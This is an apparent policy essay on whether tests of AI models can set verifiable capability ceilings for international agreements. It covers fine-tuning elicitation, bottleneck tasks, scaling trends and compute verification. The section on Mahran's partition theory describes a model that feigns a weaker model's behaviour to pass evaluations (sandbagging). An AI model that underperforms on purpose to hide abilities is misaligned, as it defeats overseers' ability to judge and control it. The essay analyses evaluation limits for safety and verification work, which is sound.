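Evaluators may lack the examples they need to draw out some of a model's abilities through fine-tuning. This matters less for misuse by people, because evaluators need to consider only what human users could get out of the model, and those users lack the examples too. It matters more when an AI system acts on its own, because it might use abilities that its testers never discovered.

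Reinforcement learning is another reply because it needs a way to check success, not an example of it. A computer can verify that an attack on a test program worked even if nobody knew the attack beforehand. But the model has to succeed sometimes, or training has nothing to strengthen. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts have about a 90% chance of all failing. Evaluators can reward partial progress or start with easier tasks, as Wallace and colleagues did when they trained on easier hacking challenges before testing on harder ones. Checking is also much harder in biology, where an experiment can take weeks.

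Neither reply deals with a rival that has examples the evaluator lacks. An intelligence service may hold hundreds of unpublished software flaws, and a weapons laboratory may have decades of experimental records. The evaluator in the hypothetical test could measure how much its score rose when it doubled its examples, and extend that trend to a larger collection. The estimate would be rough, because secret examples may also differ in kind.

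### Revealing an ability or teaching it

The opposite objection is that training may give the model an ability it didn't have. The test would then set the ceiling too high, because it would count an ability that the evaluator taught the model.

It often doesn't matter whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it, because an ability that a rival could teach the model within the budget $B$ already counts as part of its capability. Someone deciding whether to publish weights should care about the outcome, however the model acquired the skill.

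The difference matters more for an agreement that limits which models a state may build. An overestimated ceiling is safe for certifying compliance, because if the overestimate is under the limit, the model is too. But it could make lawful models look like violations, as the uncorrected Nevada formula did with Soviet nuclear tests. If the test allowed enough training, every good general-purpose model might fail.

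The speed of learning helps show whether fine-tuning recovered old knowledge or taught something new. Che and colleagues fine-tuned on biology papers, not test questions, and 16 steps is very little training. The best tampering scores they list for the unlearned models are all 71% or lower, and the original model began at roughly 71%. The most natural explanation is that the knowledge was still there and training recovered it. By contrast, the Singapore Consensus cites a study in which removing hazardous biology text from the original training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning hazardous abilities through fine-tuning as unlearning and similar methods did.

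An evaluator can use this difference by training a second model, known to lack the ability, on the same examples. If the tested model rises from 5% to 60% in 16 steps while the comparison model reaches only 12%, most of the gain probably came from an existing ability. But the comparison model has to be about as capable in general, because stronger models also learn new skills faster. It would be difficult to find two models that differ only in the relevant ability.

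The gpt-oss study suggests that teaching a model is sometimes harder than the objection implies. In hacking, training on 264 challenges with a large budget barely raised the score. In biology, most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding a browser, which any rival could also do. A larger or better set of examples might give different results.

An agreement could state how much training a test may include, so that the two sides would not have to decide which gains came from teaching. For example, it might limit a model to a score of 50% on the agreed tasks after training on 1,000 examples with $1 million of computing power. Both sides would then measure the same thing.

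### How safety cases use these tests

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three common kinds: inability (the model lacks dangerous capabilities), control (safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them), and alignment (the model is unlikely to attempt harm).

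In 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published a template for an inability argument about hacking. The developer identifies ways a model could contribute to serious cyberattacks, chooses test tasks that represent them, specifies how to run the tests and connects the results to the claim that the risk is acceptable. Fine-tuning supports the elicitation part of the argument, because without it a critic can reply that the model would have succeeded if the testers had tried a little harder.

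OpenAI's argument about gpt-oss has much the same structure. It relies on four claims: that the tasks represent real danger, that the fine-tuning drew out as much capability as the assumed attacker could, that the scores are accurate, and that "High" is the right threshold. An assessor who is 90% confident of each claim should be only about 66% confident of all four, if the doubts are independent. More fine-tuning would strengthen only the claim about fine-tuning.

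AI companies generally define their risk thresholds poorly. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 companies, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. METR suggested that developers could give outside reviewers concrete thresholds before running the evaluations that depend on them. A capability-limit agreement would have to state its threshold in the text, so the parties would be more likely to argue about whether the evaluator's training effort was as good as the rival's than about the threshold.

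## The case that easier tasks and trends reveal a ceiling

Fine-tuning needs a version of the task to train on and score, and some dangerous tasks have no safe version. Evaluators won't ask a model to help make a real pathogen, and they can't practice attacks on a rival state's power grid. Many developers therefore test easier tasks. They argue that if a dangerous task requires a particular skill, a model without that skill can't do the task. A related argument relies on trends. Abilities have grown fairly regularly with time and computing power, so an evaluator who knows when and how a rival trained a model might be able to estimate the most the model can do.

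### The weakest necessary step

Suppose that a task $T$ has steps $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and that nobody can complete it without completing all of them. Whatever the method, the whole task can't succeed more often than its least reliable step, so

$$C_B(M,T)\;\leq\;\min_i\,C_B(M,s_i)$$

Suppose a break-in requires getting into a network, taking over an administrator's account and decrypting a file. If the model can decrypt the file 2% of the time at best, the break-in can't succeed more than 2% of the time, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how well the model does the other two steps. The 2% has to be a pass@k figure that allows for as many retries as a real attacker would get.

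A single step is usually safer and cheaper to test than the whole task, so evaluators can run far more trials. They can often find worked examples of the step and fine-tune the model on them until its score stops rising. The argument is strongest when a model fails badly at an easy task even after that training, because it could then do a hard task only if the elicitation gap were enormous.

### How developers use easier tasks

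*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how AI companies apply this reasoning. In a "bottleneck" assessment, experts name a skill that would-be attackers lack and need in order to cause serious harm, and testers check whether the model supplies it. If novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory technique, testers measure whether the model can help them complete laboratory procedures. Companies may set the danger threshold at expert performance, which assumes that people working well below that level can't do serious harm.

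A "relative" assessment compares a new model with one that developers already consider safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks, they infer that it is safe too. OpenAI made this kind of argument when it compared gpt-oss with o3.

The first company safety policies added a margin, the "safety buffer". Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) planned warning tests that a model would pass well before it became dangerous. It measured the buffer in "effective compute", roughly the computing power needed to train an equally good model without improvements in training methods. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months, with a sixfold buffer. If a model failed the warning tests at an effective compute of $E$, models were supposed to be safe until at least $6E$. The next test came at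 $4E$, leaving a factor of 1.5 to spare. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

The schedule works only if a model that fails the warning test would need six times as much compute to become dangerous. The test alone can't establish that figure, which has to come from the relation between compute and ability, and that relation is much less certain than the schedule.

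### Steps that an attacker can skip

The formula above also assumes that every route to the goal passes through the step. If an attacker can choose between routes, the best available bound is a sum over all of them:

$$p(M,T,h)\;\leq\;\sum_{r}\;\min_{i\in r}\,p(M,s_i,h)$$

If an evaluator overlooks a route, this sum leaves out that route's term, which could be as large as 100%.

A model that fails an easier task may still complete a harder one that seems to depend on it. Britain's AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Its earlier simulations contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI built none into this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, by paths the designers hadn't planned. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s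 hardened cyber range* (2026), one reason was a mistake in the network's router. The designers meant attackers to take over the outward-facing machines first, but the mistake let the models skip that step by sending traffic that seemed to come from inside. If an evaluator had found that a model couldn't take over the outward-facing machines and so declared the inner network safe, the declaration would have been wrong because of an error that neither the evaluator nor the designers knew about, and real networks have many such errors.

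The Frontier Model Forum accepts that experts may name the wrong bottleneck. In its example, a model that is bad at coming up with new biological threats might still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. The Forum also points out that attackers can combine a model that is good at ideas with another that is good at carrying them out, to get past bottlenecks that would stop either alone. This matters for a capability limit because the parties would normally test models one at a time.

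Even on a fixed network, the necessary steps depend on where the attacker starts. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) tests hacking agents in two scenarios on the same simulated network. One begins on an ordinary user's workstation and has nine expert-written subtasks, while the other begins with administrator rights on a server and has ten. A state that has already stolen a password may start further along than either scenario assumes, and an evaluator won't know which passwords it has.

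Bottlenecks are probably more reliable evidence of a ceiling where physical constraints rule out other routes. Nobody can make a virus without some way of growing or assembling it, but a hacker who can't get past one defense can look for another way in.

### A failed step is another null result

Even if the step is unavoidable, failure on it shows only that testers didn't find a way to get the model to succeed, though they can search more thoroughly on one step than on a whole task.

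Evaluators can also misjudge which tasks are easier. They usually rank tasks by how long they take people, but AISI notes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that AI struggles with some tasks people do quickly and has no trouble with others people find hard. A model might therefore acquire the dangerous ability before the supposed precursor, and failing the precursor task would then be no evidence of safety.

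Scores on easier tasks can also rise quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports OpenAI's results on capture-the-flag puzzles, a common precursor test for hacking. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. A developer with a warning line at 50% would have seen its score go from well below the line to well above it between two quarterly tests.

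### Sixteen steps, then thirty-two

The Last Ones is an older AISI simulation of an attack on a weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports ten runs for each of the leading models, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average, and no model of that generation finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in 3 of its 10 runs.

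Even in March, when the best models got only halfway, the results didn't show that they lacked some skill the second half requires. No successes in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%. An average of 16 steps doesn't show a barrier either. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the run, a model that averaged 16 steps would succeed at each step about 95.3% of the time and finish about one run in five.

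The difference between the two models is also smaller than it looks. Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps across its ten runs, and 96 of them came from the three runs that finished the attack. Its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. If the two models had been equally likely to finish, all three successes would have gone to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. Mythos Preview probably was the better hacker, but the average number of steps was a poor guide to how soon a model would complete the attack.

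A long chain of steps also can't measure how well a model would do on the steps after the one where it gets stuck. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, an AISI simulation of an attack on industrial control equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching any. A newer version of the model later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

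An apparent ceiling may also reflect the tester's limits. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to keep improving with more.

### Measuring a foreign model against a known one

A foreign evaluator can use a relative assessment when it has tested many models from its own country's developers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier. AISI concluded that the two models were four to seven months behind.

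This doesn't establish a ceiling. Like OpenAI's use of o3, it depends on the earlier judgement of the reference model, and AISI's evidence about Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones was a null result from ten runs. AISI also says that it probably underestimated the Chinese models slightly, because it didn't try to tune its methods to them, as a Chinese state laboratory presumably would.

The reason for a gap can also be unclear. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A better scaffold could fix a planning problem much more easily than it could supply a missing skill.

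The size of the gap also depends on the tests. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models overall, while AISI estimated five months based on short hacking tasks. Both estimates could be right because they cover different abilities, but an agreement that limited hacking would need to use the five-month estimate.

### From computing power to ability

The trend argument starts from scaling laws. As developers train language models with more computing power, their errors in predicting the next token fall along a smooth curve:

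$$L(C)=L_\infty+a\,C^{-b}$$

$L$ is the average prediction error, called the loss, and $C$ is the training compute. $L_\infty$ is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to small training runs. Kaplan and colleagues published curves of this kind in 2020, and developers have since used them to predict a large model's loss before building it.

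A model's loss doesn't directly show what it can do. In 2022 Wei and colleagues listed many abilities that seemed to be absent from small models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. If they were right, trends couldn't establish a ceiling, because a model slightly larger than the largest one tested might have many new abilities.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly came from how researchers scored the tests. More than 92% of the abrupt abilities they examined on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for nearly correct answers. When they rescored arithmetic problems by the number of wrong digits, scores in the GPT-3 family improved smoothly with model size.

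To illustrate the effect, suppose an answer has 50 tokens that must all be correct, each with the same chance of being right.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |

The left column improves steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then shoots up. Schaeffer and his co-authors were right that an evaluator who tracks the left column can see the change coming, which is encouraging for anyone who can see output probabilities. But the danger depends on the right column, because an attack that is 95% correct usually fails. The danger can therefore rise suddenly even when the underlying skill improves smoothly, and small errors in forecasting the skill become large errors in forecasting the danger.

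### How much compute is worth

Training compute might still provide a rough ceiling for models that an evaluator can't test. A government could estimate a rival's compute from the number of chips the rival has, and assume that the rival's model is no better than the best model anyone has trained with that much compute.

This method's weakness is that developers keep getting more out of the same chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in December 2025 that better methods make training compute about 6 times as effective each year, with a range from 1 (no gain) to 50. If those rates continue, a model trained with a fixed amount of compute will be equivalent to one trained under the old methods with the following multiple of that compute.

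| Time since the evaluator's estimate | Low end (1x a year) | Central estimate (6x) | High end (50x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1 year | 1 | 6 | 50 |
| 2 years | 1 | 36 | 2,500 |

If the rival buys no more chips, a sixfold safety buffer lasts a year on the central estimate and less than six months at the high end. A developer that tests its own models every three months can tolerate this uncertainty, but a foreign inspector who visits once a year would have to assume a fiftyfold gain to be safe. That is a little less than the estimated increase in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

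More training compute doesn't always produce a better model. Epoch found that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, although GPT-5 was the stronger model. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had found it more worthwhile to put compute into reinforcement learning after the main training run than into a larger main run. Compute used after training also affects performance. Mythos Preview, for example, improved steadily when given more tokens.

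### Forecasts that failed and forecasts that held

AISI measures progress in hacking by the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, in the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI had said that its curve was neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and anyone who had used either curve as a ceiling would have been wrong within months.

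AISI couldn't say how far above the trend the new models were. The longest task in the set would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a task length. This limits the method's use for setting ceilings, because its estimates have no upper limit once models are strong enough to worry about.

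AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra, released that September, solved it in all 11 runs it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12, at a median cost of $168. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, so the success rate went from zero to 100% with no intermediate stage to serve as a warning. The router mistake made the network easier than AISI intended, and there were no human defenders, so the test itself may partly explain why the forecast failed. Even so, AISI had been raising its forecasts all year, according to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, and progress still exceeded them.

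The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice that its own findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling".

Broader measures have been more predictable. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025. It went from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, so a straight line would have predicted the increase well. A line based on the trend before April 2024 would have predicted too small an increase, because the index was then rising only about half as fast.

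The index probably held up because it averages over many abilities, so a jump in one has little effect on the total. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to any particular danger. GPT-6 Astra scored almost exactly where the index's trend would have put it, yet it solved a network that AISI had expected to remain unsolved that year. Such an index could be of some use in an agreement limiting general ability, but an agreement about hacking or biology would need trends for those abilities, which have a much worse record.

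### The margin a trend would need

A trend-based ceiling can be written as

$$U=H\cdot 2^{t/d}\cdot K$$

$H$ is the length of task the rival's best model can complete today, $t$ is the time until the next test, $d$ is the doubling time, and $K$ is a margin for models that beat the trend. The evaluator has to choose $K$, and the only guide is how far past models departed from the trend.

AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at 16 minutes. Mythos Preview came out about six months later, and its perfect record on the long tasks suggests at least eight hours, which is 30 times as long. The February trend predicts growth of about 2.4 times over six months, so $K$ would have had to be about 12. Starting from Sonnet 4.5 inflates this estimate because it wasn't the best hacker of its time, but the true figure for Mythos Preview may be well above eight hours, which would raise the estimate.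 I would treat 12 as an order of magnitude.

Suppose an agreement banned models that could complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. With a margin of 12, and growth of 2.4 times between six-monthly inspections, an inspector could be comfortable only if the rival's best model managed less than about 80 minutes today. Annual inspections would lower that to about 35 minutes, even if $K$ stayed the same. Many models already exceed both figures, so an agreement with this limit would have had to start before they existed. The calculation also leaves out the elicitation gap. AISI deliberately understates what models can do, by using a token cap and a simple scaffold, to keep results comparable from year to year. An inspector would have to add another margin for what a state could get from the same model.

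## The case that no test of a model can give a ceiling

Whether evaluators rely on clean runs, output probabilities, fine-tuning or trends, they can't rule out that an untried method would get more from the model. They can only use past experience to guess how much more. Some researchers think no amount of testing will improve on that guess. If they are right, states can't verify a capability limit by testing each other's models and would have to limit something else.

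### No way to know when elicitation is complete

The best-known version of the argument comes from Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote it in 2024 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Testers who fail to get a dangerous result can always ask whether more training, a better scaffold or a new way of using the model would have got it. To infer a ceiling from that failure, they would have to know either that their method was the best available or how far it fell short of the best. Nobody can calculate from a model's weights what the best method would achieve, the way an engineer can calculate the load at which a steel beam of known size will fail.

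Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71%, but they also point to benchmarks where scores for the same underlying model often rose steadily as people kept working on them. Whenever testers stop, they can't tell how close they are to the best score the model could reach.

Models can also pick up skills during a task from examples, instructions and error messages in the text they are working on, which researchers call in-context learning. A model that narrowly fails a test of each skill needed for an attack would look safe, yet it might learn the missing skills partway through a long attempt. This weakens the argument from easier tasks, because a model's score on the weakest step limits its success at the whole attack only if testers measured that step after the model had learned all it could on the way.

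Testers also have to decide which abilities to look for. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model, trained on genetic data as well as text, that spots a biological threat no human has thought of, so nobody would have written a test for it.

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse by people who are worse than the evaluators at drawing out a model's abilities, though the evaluators would still have to find every route those people could exploit. They also note that a sophisticated attacker may find it easier to do the harm directly than to spend heavily on a model no better than the attacker's own experts, at least until models exceed human ability or automate attacks on a large scale. Neither point helps much with a capability-limit agreement, where the possible misuser is the state whose engineers built the model.

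### What an evaluator can perceive

Barnett and Thiergart's argument is about how hard the testers tried. Mahran's partition theory, published in October 2026, starts instead from the principle that evaluators can judge only by distinctions they can perceive.

An agent's perception divides the inputs a model might receive into cells, like lines drawn on a sheet of paper. The agent knows which cell an input falls in but can't tell apart two inputs in the same cell, so it answers both in the same way.

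Suppose the evaluator and the model each have a grid over the sheet. If the model's grid includes all the evaluator's lines, the model can always work out which of the evaluator's cells an input is in. It can also ignore any extra lines of its own and answer as a model without them would. If the model's grid lacks one of the evaluator's lines, the model gives the same answer to two inputs that the evaluator distinguishes. If no answer is right for both, it must fail at least one of them.

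Mahran's example uses 20 worked solutions to a problem. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. One judge looks only at final answers, so the grid for that judge has ten cells. Another judge also looks at the reasoning, which gives a grid of 20 cells. In Mahran's echo test, a judge sends the model a solution and accepts any reply the judge can't tell apart from it. The table counts the solutions each model fails if it otherwise answers as well as it can.

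| Model | Judge who sees only final answers | Judge who also sees the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sees everything and cooperates | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sees everything but pretends not to see the reasoning | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Sees only final answers | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Sees only final answers and mistakes 8 for 3 | 2 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

Three very different models get perfect scores from the judge who sees only final answers. The sharper judge can establish that the cooperative model sees the reasoning, which raises the lower bound, but still gets identical results from the model that pretends not to see it and the model that really can't. Only the model that confuses 8 with 3 is sure to fail with either judge. Mahran calls this a one-sided bound. A pass proves that the model draws at least the evaluator's distinctions, but the replies don't show that it draws no others.

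The table also shows why it is risky to treat failure as a sign of concealment. Under that rule, the judge who sees only final answers would accuse the honest model that confuses two digits and clear the one that is pretending.

More generally, a model that draws every distinction a weaker model draws could copy the weaker model's behaviour exactly. No evaluator who sees only behaviour could then tell them apart, however skilled. Harder questions and better scaffolds wouldn't help, because the stronger model would respond to them as the weaker one does. A more skilled evaluator could notice an imperfect copy, but would learn only that the two models differ. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume the model is cooperating.

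His remedy is evidence the model can't influence, such as a system log it can't write to. A foreign evaluator would usually have to get that log from the developer, who may be hiding the ability.

### Limits of the partition theory

Mahran's paper is a recent single-author preprint that other researchers have had little time to check. Its proofs are short and follow closely from the definitions, so the main doubts are about the assumptions.

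The theory covers discrimination, the ability to tell prompts apart, which is necessary for competence but doesn't guarantee it. A program that can only copy its input still passes the echo test. Mahran accepts that, by his definition, any system that can repeat its prompt word for word already draws every distinction between prompts. The part of the theory that exposes coarse models therefore rarely applies to language models, whose wrong answers count as failures of competence.

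The other half of the argument shows that a suitable set of replies exists, but it assumes that the model can compute them. To pass as an older model on 1,000 questions, the new model would have to identify which ones the older model gets wrong. A developer who has the older model could train the new one to do this, so the assumption is more worrying when a rival state is involved than when a model acts alone.

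Mahran's result also applies only while the weights stay fixed. He treats a fine-tuned model as a different agent, so he hasn't shown that the fine-tuning tests OpenAI ran on gpt-oss are useless. Barnett and Thiergart's objection does cover fine-tuning, but it is weaker because it concerns what nobody yet knows how to measure, whereas Mahran proves that a certain kind of evidence can't settle the question.

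Two explanations can also fit the evidence equally well without being equally likely. An evaluator with good reason to think that a developer is honest can still take a model's failure as evidence that it lacks the ability. Mahran's theorem means that this trust has to come from something other than the model's answers.

### A ceiling for a stated budget

Defenders of ceilings have a good reply to the sceptics. They can accept that tests can't establish everything a model could ever do, because an agreement needs only a bound on $C_B$, which already excludes unlimited attempts and decades of further research. The elicitation method also matters enough to be worth specifying in an agreement. *Frontier Lag* cites work by METR on certain multi-step tasks, in which changing the method made much more difference than changing the model version.

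Barnett and Thiergart's exception for weaker attackers is itself a bound relative to a budget, so they accept the principle. But a stated budget only tells inspectors how far to search. They still have to know whether they found the best method within it. Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, another single-author preprint, separates what a system could ever do from what it can do within fixed resources. For one test on $N$ randomly drawn tasks, his bound on the best average success rate amounts to

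$$C_B \;\leq\; \hat p+\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

$\hat p$ is the success rate the testers measured, $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of error, and $\varepsilon$, the elicitation gap, is the most by which their method could fall short of the best method within the budget. At a 5% risk of error, the last term is 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 tasks and 0.4 with 100,000. Adding tasks does not reduce $\varepsilon$, and Liu's theorem takes its size as given.

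Liu also shows why an agreement would have to list its tasks. If each task has a yes-or-no answer and success on one reveals nothing about the others, an evaluator's average error can be as high as half the share of the rival's possible uses that the tests didn't cover. If the listed tasks cover 80% of those uses, the error could be 10 points. If the possible tasks are so varied that each has a negligible share, the worst-case error stays at 50 points after any finite number of tests, the same as assuming a 50% chance of success on every task. These worst cases are too pessimistic for real tasks, since a model that can exploit one kind of software flaw can often exploit similar ones. But a ceiling on an agreed list still applies to other tasks only as far as they resemble those on the list.

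A fixed budget also buys better methods over time. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* argues that abilities seen only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread. A ceiling that covered only the methods known on the day of the test would be easier to support, but it would therefore protect the parties for less time.

The sceptics' argument matters more the closer a model is to the limit. Nobody needs a theory of elicitation to be confident that a model that can barely write a grammatical sentence won't break into a power company. Even a very generous guess at $\varepsilon$ leaves it far below any limit worth negotiating. Part of that confidence comes from knowing how small the model is and how little training it had, which fits Barnett and Thiergart's claim that a failed test isn't strong evidence on its own. Near the limit, where a competing developer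 has strong reasons to build, whether a model is judged to be under it depends on $\varepsilon$, which nobody can measure reliably.

### Limiting what goes into a model

Barnett and Thiergart admit that they have no adequate answer to what would make AI systems safe. In the meantime, they recommend giving auditors the same access as developers and setting red lines well below the level that would be appropriate if tests were reliable. A developer whose model crossed a red line would halt until it had a principled argument for safety. This duty, like others that begin when a model shows a named ability, requires only lower bounds on the model's abilities.

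Other work from MIRI concerns what states could check besides capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China could verify a cap on training compute when each might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Inspectors would start with the chips. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register new chips there and follow them to known data centres, with cameras and spot checks to make sure they stay. The millions of chips already in use would be harder to find, because nobody has kept a central record of them.

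Inspectors would then have to show that nobody was using the chips for a prohibited training run. One way is to repeat parts of a permitted run. The operator keeps a log of the data, the code and regular copies of the weights. Inspectors choose some segments, run them again in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results. Confirming the declared run this way would take much less computing power than the original did.

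Another method limits the links between chips. Chips that train one large model together constantly exchange updates, while chips that answer users' questions need to send out very little. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. A group could still serve a text model but couldn't usefully join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart thought this could be ready in less than a year with existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. It would hinder services that handle images or video, and better techniques for training across slow links might defeat it.

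A third approach is to account for the chips' time. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and inspectors can confirm how the operator used 95% of them. That leaves 1.08 million chip-hours unaccounted for, so a prohibited run that needs 5 million could not have happened there. In practice the accounting is less exact, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run declared at $10^{25}$ operations might take $1.5\times10^{25}$, and an operator could pass off secret training as repetition.

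*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, puts such methods into a single framework. Inspectors have to establish that declarations about the use of computing power are accurate, that the declared uses follow the rules, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that no large data centres are hidden. A rational cheat would target the weakest check, so strengthening the others adds little.

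For each check, Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. The human sources could be ready fairly soon. The technical ones can probably be evaded until researchers solve a long list of problems.

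### Counting chips instead of methods

The sceptics' alternative also depends on a claim of absence, that there is no hidden data centre. It is still an improvement, because chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories. If inspectors miss 1% of a country's AI computing power, a secret project has at most that 1% to work with. Missing one method of drawing out a model's abilities puts no such limit on how far testers underestimate it, as the first tests of GPT-4 Turbo showed.

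What the inspectors learn, however, is about how a model was made.

| Check | What inspectors could establish | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracking chips | How much computing power each side has | How good a model it could train with that power |
| Repeating parts of a logged run | That the declared data and code produced the declared model | What the model can do |
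| Slow links or accounting for chip-hours | That no large undeclared run took place | What smaller runs added to existing models |

Computing power predicts ability only roughly, and Scher and Thiergart themselves doubt that the size of a training run will remain a good enough sign of danger. As developers learn to do more with the same chips, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap.

A cap also does not restrict existing models or cheap ways to improve them. The methods in Baker and colleagues' framework are meant for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would provide about 2.9 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the $1 million computing budget in OpenAI's gpt-oss test would buy 500,000 chip-hours. A state could give a permitted model that much extra training in hacking and stay far below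 the scale that inspectors watch for.

Rules about training data come closer to limiting a particular ability. An agreement could ban certain biological data, and inspectors could look for it in the logged runs. The study cited in the Singapore Consensus found that removing hazardous biology text made a model much harder to retrain for harm, which suggests such a rule could work. But Baker and colleagues say their methods could verify a rule covering 90% of a leading model's training data, not necessarily one covering all of it. A developer might add the banned data in a small run afterwards.

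Supervised data centres could also give inspectors a secure place to test models. Scher and Thiergart think confirming which model is running there is mostly a solvable engineering problem, but they are less hopeful about proving that testers have drawn out the model's full ability, which they say "may be impossible" for sufficiently advanced systems.

Baker and colleagues don't expect verification to hold back any ability indefinitely, since chips and training methods will keep improving. They would use it to watch the largest projects, so that governments understand new abilities early and can prepare defences before those abilities spread. For that purpose, governments need tests that reveal an ability soon after it appears, and a lower bound on what a model can do is enough.

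## How much testers miss in a model that hides nothing

Sceptics and defenders of ceilings agree that testers usually get less out of a model than someone else eventually could, but they disagree about the size of this elicitation gap. If the gap is small and steady, an agreement can cover it with a margin, as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's monitors did with errors in yield estimates. If the gap is sometimes huge and nobody can tell when, a safe margin would be too wide to use. The best evidence on the gap's size comes from cases in which people tested one model in several ways and nobody was trying to hide anything.

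### One model, several scores

The GPT-4 Turbo result from 2024 is old, but Glazunov and Brand (2024), who described Project Naptime for Google's security team, published the changes that took the model from the bad score to the good one. The original benchmark gave the model a program's whole source code and required a single answer, with no room for reasoning. Naptime let the model reason at length, browse the code, run scripts and use a debugger for up to 16 steps, and it checked each answer automatically. They also reran the original prompt and got 2% for GPT-4 Turbo, where the benchmark's makers had reported 5%.

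| Model | Original prompt, one attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
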